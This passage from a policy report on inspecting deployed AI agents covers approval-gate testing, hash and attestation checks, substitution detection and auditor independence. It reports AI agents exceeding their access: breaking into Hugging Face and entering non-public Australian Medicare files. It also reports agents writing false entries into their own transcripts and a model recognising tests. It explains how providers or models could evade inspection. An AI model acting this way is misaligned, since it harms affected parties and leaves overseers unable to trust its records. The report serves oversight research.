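[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 60, this gives about 63% to 84%. If the assistant proposed 200 real violations a year and they were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the approvers would let about 50 through, with a range of roughly 30 to 75. A lawmaker could set a minimum catch rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%, the approvers would have to stop 29 out of 29 planted violations, because someone with a true rate of 90% would do that less than 5% of the time.

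Several things can make this result look better than it is:

- An approver who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. The inspector has to report the share of ordinary requests that the approver refused alongside the catch rate.
- People miss more when violations are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images, and 30% of those that appeared in one image in a hundred.
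- The formula treats the tests as independent. If three employees handled all 60, one careless person could account for most of the misses, and the true uncertainty is larger.
- Staff who know that a test is under way may concentrate harder than usual.

Good tests take a long time because planted violations have to be rare. At one planted violation per 1,000 ordinary actions, 60 tests take 60,000 actions, or 15 full shifts for the employee who handles 4,000 a day. The company could run the tests all year and tell its staff that they happen, but not when, which might improve their attention. The results wouldn't show how carefully anyone worked before the tests began, so an inspector checking a claim about last March would still depend on click times, refusals and case files.

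### Single actions or batches

A company with 4,000 actions a day may ask to approve them in batches. This helps only when the actions in a batch have something in common that the approver can check once, because the total time available stays the same. If the employee handles 200 batches of 20, each batch gets 144 seconds, which is still 7.2 seconds per action. For 20 renewal reminders with the same text, the employee could spend 60 seconds on the text and four seconds on each name and policy number, for a total of 140 seconds. If the employee approved them one at a time, they would see the same text 20 times and probably stop reading it.

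But with batch approval, one careless click can release 20 emails, and a single wrong recipient is easy to overlook in a list. An inspector can measure this with planted tests, by hiding one violation in an otherwise correct batch and comparing how often approvers catch it with how often they catch violations in single requests. Without such results, a rule could reasonably allow batches only if the list is complete before the approver sees it, every recipient and attachment is visible, and the approver can remove individual items.

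The working definition of an approval-gated system requires a separate decision on each action, so even well-designed batch approval would need an exception in the law. An exception seems justified for uniform, low-risk messages. The case for approving each action separately is stronger for payments, legal commitments and anything that discloses personal data, because one mistake can be harmful and hard to reverse.

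A lawmaker could also shorten the list of actions that need approval, for example to irreversible ones. Anthropic estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that 0.8% of the agent actions it studied on its API appeared irreversible. At that rate, 32 of the 4,000 daily actions would need a decision, and the employee would have 15 minutes for each. A far larger share of the broker's actions would need approval, since every email to a customer is irreversible. The broker would have to hire more approvers or let the assistant send fewer emails.

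## Matching the inspected system to the one in use

An inspector who has read the scaffolding, tested the weights and timed the approvals has examined one copy of a system on particular days, and the insurance broker's customers may be dealing with a different one. The provider could show the inspector build 118 of its scaffolding while its servers run build 121, or send some requests to a cheaper model. The inspector therefore has to establish that the same weights, scaffolding and settings serve real users, and check again after updates. Regulators of slot machines and cars have long faced the same problem.

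### Slot machine software

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) bars manufacturers from distributing a slot machine, and casinos from offering it, until the state has approved it or ordered a field test. The Board may demand two working models and take them apart at the manufacturer's expense. Its laboratory then writes an explanation of how the machine works. Within 15 business days, the manufacturer must correct or accept the explanation and certify under penalty of perjury that the final version is accurate. An AI regulator could use the same procedure before approving a system, since a provider has less room to be vague when it must swear to the inspector's description than when it writes its own.

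Gambling regulators record a "signature" of the approved software, usually a hash of the program files. Washington State's regulators compare this signature with the software that casinos receive, according to the Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*. *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023) describes the check on the casino floor. The inspector connects a laptop to a machine by cable and instructs the machine to calculate its own signature. The inspector starts the next machine while the first one works, and later compares the results with the laboratory's signatures. In the older method, the inspector switches the machine off, removes its storage and reads it in a separate device.

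The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) also require automatic checks. A machine must verify its programs whenever it powers up and must not run if the check fails. Games that run from a server need a check at least every 24 hours and on demand. Nobody acting alone may get administrator access to such a server, and its log must show who changed which program, when and why. *Part E*, from Ontario's regulator, AGCO, likewise requires checks before startup, at regular intervals and on demand. The results go into an unalterable report that AGCO can read.

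One objection is that a hacked machine could report the signature that the inspector expects. Toms, who works for the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, replies that a laboratory tested the signature code before anyone installed it, but a hacker could replace that code along with the game. His better reply is that inspectors can still remove the storage and check it externally. He recommends the laptop method as a complement to that check.

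Adding a fresh random number, called a seed, to the hash calculation prevents a machine from storing the right answer in advance. The Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission (2025) requires casino control systems that store expected results to keep at least five for each game, calculated from random seeds, and to replace them daily. But a machine that keeps an approved copy beside the altered program can hash the approved copy with any seed. AI servers have the same weakness and much more storage for a second copy.

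A daily check at a known hour would never catch a company that ran different software for an hour at some other time of day. If the inspector instead picks a random moment each day, each check has a 1 in 24 chance of falling in that hour, and 71 checks give a 95% chance that at least one does.

### An inspector who cheated

Ronald Harris was one of only five people who reviewed electronic games for the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. He secretly wrote a program for the laptops that field inspectors used to check slot machines. When a colleague connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed code that made the machine pay a jackpot after a particular sequence of coins, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*.

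Harris also learned to predict the numbers in some electronic keno games. In January 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City and tried to collect it in cash without identification, which led the police to Harris. A Nevada judge later sentenced Harris to seven years in prison. The prosecutor said the illegal jackpots totaled at least $42,000 and that nobody knew the full amount.

Harris's colleagues spread his program by carrying out their inspections correctly. An inspection tool should therefore be able to read a system but not change it, and someone other than the tool's author should check its hash before each visit. Read-only inspection is harder for AI because some useful tests require changing the system. For example, the European Commission may modify a model's state during an evaluation, so it should do this on a copy that serves no customers.

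### Volkswagen's test detection

Comparing signatures would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars it sold ran the same software as the cars that regulators tested. From 2008 to 2015 the company sold diesel cars that fully controlled their nitrogen oxide emissions only during official tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, driven at a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved.

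The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had West Virginia University measure three diesel cars on ordinary American roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The organisation had expected American diesels to be fairly clean. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 that it had programmed the cars to cheat on emissions tests.

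Computer scientists in Germany and the United States then analysed the engine software. They found code that compared the car's distance and time with the official test patterns. In 2017 they reported that an automated search of about 900 versions of engine software had found potential test-detection code in more than 400. By then they knew what to look for. The road measurements had revealed the excess emissions without access to the code, and analysing the code showed how the cars produced them.

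A mail gateway's record of emails to real customers is the broker's assistant's equivalent of a road measurement. An inspector can use it to find an unapproved email even if the assistant passed every test. For a similar reason, the EU made portable road measurements part of vehicle approval in 2016.

### What each method for AI can match

Five methods can help to connect an inspected AI system with the one in use, but none covers all its parts.

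| Method | Weights | Scaffolding | Settings and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | Yes, if a trusted party calculates them | Yes, if the build is reproducible | Only those stored in the hashed files |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, on machines in the scheme | Yes, on machines in the scheme | Only those included in the measurement |
| Statistical test of answers | Often | No | No |
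| Recalculating recorded answers | Yes, within numerical error | Only the input that it gave the model | Only settings such as temperature |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Not in current systems for language models | No |

### Hashes and reproducible builds

An inspector can hash the weights file during the evaluation and compare the result with a hash of the file on the provider's servers. This takes very little computation because the computer only has to read the file once. But the same model can have several legitimate hashes, because providers often quantize weights, which means storing the numbers with less precision to save memory, and each quantized version is a different file. The inspector therefore needs a list of approved versions and a reason to believe that each one behaves like the model they tested.

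Scaffolding needs another step, because inspectors read source code while servers often run a compiled or packaged version of it. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If the build is reproducible, the inspector can build the program, hash it and compare the result with the hash of the file on the server. Many builds are not reproducible for harmless reasons, such as a time stamp in the package, so developers have to remove these differences first.

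The inspector should also hash the list of tools, the standing instructions and the approval settings. Those hashes still wouldn't cover the assistant's permission to send mail, which may be set only in the broker's mail system. A provider could also send the hash of the approved file while running a different one, as a hacked slot machine could.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Attestation addresses this problem by having a chip, instead of the provider, report what is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype with secure enclaves on Amazon's cloud. It works as follows:

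1. The hardware hashes the software that the enclave loads and signs the result with a key that nobody can extract.
2. The provider and the auditor check this statement. The provider then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
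4. When a customer uses the model later, another enclave compares the hash of its weights with the published one and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that identifies the model, the customer's request and the audit score.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. It cost $2.61 on a comparable machine without an enclave, so using ordinary processors raised the cost about 22 times and the enclave then roughly doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with similar protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 they noted that this protection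 did not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

Apple uses attestation commercially in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the server software in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to a server that attests to running a listed version. Outsiders can examine the published software, but they have to trust Apple's chips, because Apple makes both the servers and the phones.

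Every attestation scheme requires trusting the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the weights or the test questions.

Even flawless attestation shows only which code ran, not whether that code complies with the rule. If the broker's scaffolding sends emails without approval, the chip will still attest to it, so someone has to read the code that the hash identifies. The code may also download its list of tools or approval settings after it starts, in which case the first measurement doesn't cover them. The inspector should require the enclave to include a hash of the current settings in each signed statement.

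Attestation also provides no information about machines outside the scheme. A provider could attest ten servers for the inspector and serve most customers from a hundred others. Apple addresses this by making the customer's device refuse to use an unattested server. The broker could similarly set its mail gateway to accept the assistant's messages only from a machine with a valid, recent attestation. The provider's other machines could then produce text but not send email through the broker's account.

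### Detecting a substituted model from its answers

Customers who can't see a provider's servers can still test the answers they receive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. It warns that a dishonest provider might evade testing by detecting test questions and answering them with the advertised model, or by randomly mixing answers from both models.

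*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for such mixing that uses only the returned text and a local copy of the advertised model. For each answer, the auditor calculates how surprising its tokens are to that model. If sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ the average surprise that the model would expect there and σₜ² its variance, the answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

An answer with a total surprise of 70, where the model would expect 50 with a standard deviation of 5, scores 4. Honest providers also change their outputs, for example by adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores of all the answers are centered around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many high scores suggest that another model wrote some of the answers. The threshold comes from trial runs of the real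 model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on a GPU. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the chance of detection depended heavily on which model it was. The short answers below had at most 30 tokens, while the longer ones had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

| Advertised model | Secret substitute | Detected from short answers | Detected from longer answers |
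|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper model in the same family | 89% | 100% |

Doubling the number of requests didn't help in the case with a 0% detection rate. The newer test is still a clear improvement on two earlier ones, which detected none of the 10% mixtures in a comparison on short answers. The researchers had adapted those earlier tests for the comparison, so the original versions might do better in other conditions.

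The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. An inspector who audited 1,000 honest companies could wrongly flag up to 69 of them. Auditing the flagged companies again with fresh questions would reduce this to about five, if the two audits' errors were independent. An alarm is a good reason to demand records, but it is too weak to justify a fine on its own.

Outsiders can use this test only on models with public weights, though a regulator could also use it on a private model whose weights it has obtained. *API-TAIL* is designed to treat a provider's added standing instructions as legitimate variation, so an inspector can't rely on it to detect that someone has deleted an instruction such as "ask before sending". It also doesn't test tools or permissions.

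### Recalculating an answer

If the inspector has the weights and the original input, the most direct check is to run the model again and compare the answers. Even an honest provider's answer may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order inside a GPU can depend on how many other customers' requests it is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token.

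Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences of this kind. Many services choose each token by adding a random number to the model's score for every candidate and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can reproduce them. For candidate i,

total = scoreᵢ + temperature × random numberᵢ

Suppose the model scores "approve" at 5.0 and "refuse" at 4.6, the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. Adding each random number to its score gives 5.2 and 5.5, so the service should output "refuse". If its record shows "approve" instead, the gap is 0.3. Rounding might explain a few small gaps, but not frequent large ones, so the inspector averages the gaps over hundreds of tokens and compares the result with runs known to use the inspected model.

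In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model quantized to four bits from the original almost perfectly. The provider does no extra computation, and the inspector can process a finished answer several times faster than the provider generated it. Differences between GPU types make an honest provider's results vary more, which can hide a small change. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues struggled to detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the inspector's GPUs differed from the provider's.

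An inspector can apply this method to answers that customers have already received. When the model produced those answers, there was no way to tell which ones would be checked, so test detection is of little use. The inspector should get the customers' copies of the answers, because the provider could edit its own. A rule should also fix how the provider chooses seeds, for instance by calculating them from the request number. Otherwise the provider could try many seeds and keep the answer it preferred.

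The comparison may also provide evidence about the scaffolding, because the model's answer depends on its whole input, including the list of functions. If the provider deleted "send email" from the recorded list after the event, the recalculated answer would probably diverge from the real one at some point. Nobody appears to have tested this use, and a short answer might be the same with either list.

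In a related approach, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. Two tokens can be enough to detect four-bit quantization. But the fingerprint proves only that the model processed the text, so a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and submit a valid fingerprint.

These methods can also help catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A company with such a bug could sincerely certify that it was running the approved model.

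### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it calculated an answer correctly with particular weights, without revealing the weights. The inspector doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware or hold a copy of the model. This is the strongest guarantee of the five, but it is far too slow for daily use. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 2,000-token answer from a slightly larger model, another system would need about 23 days for the preparatory step and 18 more for the proof.

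Such a proof also covers only the model's calculation. It could show that the approved weights produced a request to send an email, but not that the scaffolding waited for approval. Until these proofs take much less computation, a regulator would do better to recalculate a random sample of answers.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect a test, but language models sometimes detect one without being designed to. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced text suggesting that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. The model may have detected tests more often than that, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Such text doesn't prove that the model behaved differently, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

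In an announced inspection, the provider knows the date and often the account, so it could send the inspector's requests to the approved system and everyone else's to another. Breaking the rule during an announced test is still strong evidence against an assistant, but if the assistant passes, the inspector should repeat the test at an unannounced time from an ordinary customer account, using realistic letters, and compare the results.

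An assistant with no function for sending email and no mail password can't send email, whether or not the model recognises a test. Test recognition is a greater risk for claims about the model's own behaviour, such as the claim that it writes accurate summaries for the person who approves its actions. An inspector who reads the scaffolding should also search for code that treats particular accounts, addresses or dates differently, because a developer could use it to change the system's behaviour during inspections, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

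### Which changes should trigger a new check

AI products can change within days and keep the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update a few days later because the model had become too flattering. An inspector who tested the model that week could have filed a report on a version that was no longer in use. The scaffolding and the broker's settings also change, each on its own schedule.

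A regulator can't inspect every change in advance, and security fixes shouldn't have to wait for an inspection. Nevada limits the work by defining which changes count as a "modification" that needs prior written approval. The definition includes any change to a control program, meaning software that affects whether a player wins or loses. It excludes replacing a component with one the state has already approved. It also excludes changes to graphics and sound, unless players need the graphics or sound to understand the game. In an emergency, the Board's chair can approve a fix orally, and the manufacturer must apply in writing within 15 days.

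A rule for AI could similarly concentrate on whatever determines which actions take effect. The table is a proposal based on Nevada's approach.

| Change | Tool-only rule | Approval-gated rule |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, wider permission or new password | Approval in advance | Approval in advance |
| New way to start a run, or a longer limit on time or steps | Approval in advance | Notice, unless it could bypass or repeat an approval |
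| Code of the approval gate, or the setting that controls it | Not applicable | Approval in advance |
| Wording or layout of the approval screen | Not applicable | Approval in advance, with a new planted test |
| New weights | Notice and a new hash | Notice, a new hash and a new test of the summaries that approvers read |
| Standing instructions | A log entry | A log entry, and a new test if they affect those summaries |
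| Return to an approved version | A log entry | A log entry |
| Urgent security fix | Immediate installation, written request within 15 days | The same |

The table includes the approval screen because people need it to understand what they are approving, which is also why Nevada doesn't exempt all graphics.

New weights need less attention under a tool-only rule, because the rule depends on what the system can reach, but this holds only if the system's permissions are narrow. If the assistant can run code on a machine with internet access, a more capable model may find a route that the old one missed, so the inspector should test the system again.

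Many small changes can add up to a different product without any of them needing approval. Nevada's chair can decide that a modified machine is different enough to count as a new one. An AI regulator could have the same power, and could also require a full inspection every year regardless of what has changed.

The broker would need a duty of its own, since it can widen permissions without involving the provider. Under Nevada law, anyone who operates a machine with an unapproved significant modification is already subject to disciplinary action (Justia, *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes*, 2020). If each entry in the deployment log includes a hash of the scaffolding and its settings, the inspector can search for any hash that isn't on the approved list and find out when an unapproved version was in use.

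## Who inspects, and why developers would tell the truth

Whoever checks the insurance broker's assistant needs access, technical skill and some independence from the companies under inspection. In 2026, private organisations carried out some of the closest examinations of AI companies, at the companies' own invitation, although government officials seem the obvious choice for the job.

### Four kinds of inspector

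| Inspector | What they can see | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | Whatever the law allows, including records that other companies hold | The developer neither chooses nor pays them, but politicians control their budget | Taxpayers pay, and specialists are scarce |
| Outside auditor paid by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | The developer can hire someone else next year | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars for a large developer |
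| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools, staff and unpublished data, as far as the developer permits | They rely on the developer for access, even if they take no fee | Staff time, and computing that the developer may supply free |
| Whistleblower | What they saw in their own job, including things no inspector knew to ask about | The developer doesn't control their account, but they may have a grievance | Little for the regulator, perhaps a career for the whistleblower |

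Developers also audit themselves. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders don't find such audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outside auditors reduce conflicts of interest but may lack critical data. An embedded evaluator is a compromise, an outsider who works at the developer's office with some of an employee's access.

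Whistleblowers are most useful for finding systems that nobody has declared. If the broker secretly runs a second copy of its assistant, no inspector will think to ask for its logs, but the employee who set it up knows it exists. One employee's account may be mistaken or malicious, so a regulator should treat it as a reason to demand records, not as proof. Illinois's new AI law strengthens the duty to have internal channels for such reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but a report that never leaves the company doesn't help an outside inspector.

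### Auditors who depend on their clients

Even an honest auditor can have reasons to be lenient when the developer is paying. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* says that payment must not depend on the result, but concedes that this isn't enough, because an auditor may fear losing future work after an unfavourable report. It would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, require a waiting period before anyone moves between the auditor and the company, and standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from a larger market for audits.

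In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audits leading AI developers could not easily stay under these limits because there are so few of them. If it had six clients paying equal fees, each would supply 16.7%, so it would need a seventh client, or other business, to get below 15%.

A regulator could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For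 some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several conditions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Measuring emissions is also simpler than auditing an AI company.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

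*Frontier AI Auditing* also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest is a short test of one product, and the highest is permanent monitoring of a whole company. The dates and costs below are the proposal's estimates from January 2026, and it calls the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Main evidence | What it can find | What it can miss | Readiness | Cost |
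|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of API access, some documents, interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Achievable now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence, selective use of favourable test results | Undisclosed systems, problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
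| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

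At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. At AAL-3, the audit's conclusions are very likely to be true, but according to the proposal, a highly suspicious party would probably still refuse to rely on them when the stakes are very high.

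Only AAL-4 would rule out significant deception by the audited company. The proposal describes AAL-4 as infeasible today and AAL-3 as very difficult at best. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The 2027 dates for the upper levels depend on large research investments starting soon.

### Which level each rule would need

The match below between levels and rules is our own. AAL-1 is too low for either rule because the auditor would have to accept the company's description of its permissions and approvals.

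AAL-2 could be enough for a tool-only rule that covers one named system. In the broker's case, the auditor would read the scaffolding, confirm that customers get the same version, and ask the mail system's administrator what the assistant's account can do. An approval-gated rule needs the continuous monitoring of AAL-3, because a gate that works during a two-month audit may fail months later, and employees may stop reading the emails once the auditor has left.

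A rule that covers every system a company runs is harder to enforce. An AAL-2 auditor could declare the broker's official assistant compliant and never learn about a second one. An AAL-3 auditor would probably find it, but only AAL-4 is designed for a company prepared to hide a small system and lie about it, and nobody can yet provide that level of assurance under either rule.

The levels depend on how much the auditor has to trust the company. Independent records, such as an outside mail company's delivery log, can therefore partly make up for a lower level without years of monitoring.

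### Audit laws and promises in 2026

Illinois has enacted an audit requirement that California and New York lack. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From that year, each developer that builds advanced models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year.

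Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises the conditions for an audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor must also get access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026).

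These conditions resemble some of the safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers only the Act's requirements for a safety framework, which each developer writes for itself. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the framework's subjects, such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal use of models. Unless the developer had promised in its framework that a system would take no actions, an auditor would not check whether it does.

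Two California bills concern auditors. SB 813 would officially recognise private bodies that verify the safety of AI systems, and its 2025 version also offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. In July, DLA Piper described the Illinois act as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits, but California's legislative session didn't end until August, so that description doesn't establish the status of either bill in December. DLA Piper also mentions a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license the organisations that developers hire for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

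The voluntary White House accord has much earlier deadlines. Six companies signed it in September and promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, government officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

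- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls.
- By the same day, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

So the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have standards for the controls those auditors will examine. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they recognise the importance of audit standards and plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. One planned control is meant to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". A tool-only rule has a similar purpose, but an auditor can't check this control until somebody lists which systems a model is expected to access. The accord may not stay voluntary,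 since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

Also in September, Anthropic unilaterally pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither pledge gives an evaluator a legal right to stay if the company withdraws it.

### What METR could check at OpenAI

The investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face gives an idea of what embedded evaluators can learn. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the breach. OpenAI planned for the three investigators to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice. They examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but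 used about $400,000 in free API credits.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. For the first two days, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, METR received a much broader set. It traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and confirmed that the set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

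Important gaps remained:

- OpenAI had taken the main model out of use, and METR had to ask the company for data instead of retrieving it from the company's systems.
- It couldn't rule out that agents had altered or deleted records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries that the agents had made themselves, although METR found only small, obvious ones.
- The agreed scope excluded the full extent of the breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.
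- The volume of data forced the researchers to delegate much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Those agents made mistakes, and METR couldn't exclude the possibility that they had been deceptive.

Here the AI agents tried to falsify the log, whereas inspectors usually worry that the company might do so. Even an honest company might therefore hand over a false log.

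METR also says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator who takes no fee can therefore still depend on the company's goodwill. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and suggested that legislation should compel access after sufficiently severe incidents.

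Compulsory access could also be deeper. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes investigators need to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents to do a thorough investigation. The researchers could do neither at OpenAI.

### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

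In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI gave an agent a question about public spending on medicines. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained access to non-public files on a government website that reports statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the following months from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

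| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the website offline | 88 |
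| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach | 97 |

Probably nobody knew about the breach for most of the first 54 days. The government's systems did not detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident.

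OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days before Australia did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

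A 15-day reporting deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, would have brought the email forward by two weeks. It wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, because the company hadn't yet found anything to report, but closer monitoring of the test runs might have.

The first notice, an email of 10 September, said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this eight days later. But OpenAI's later public statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. Even if OpenAI discovered this only after sending the notice, a regulator who had closed the case at that point would have relied on a wrong answer.

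### When silence is bad news

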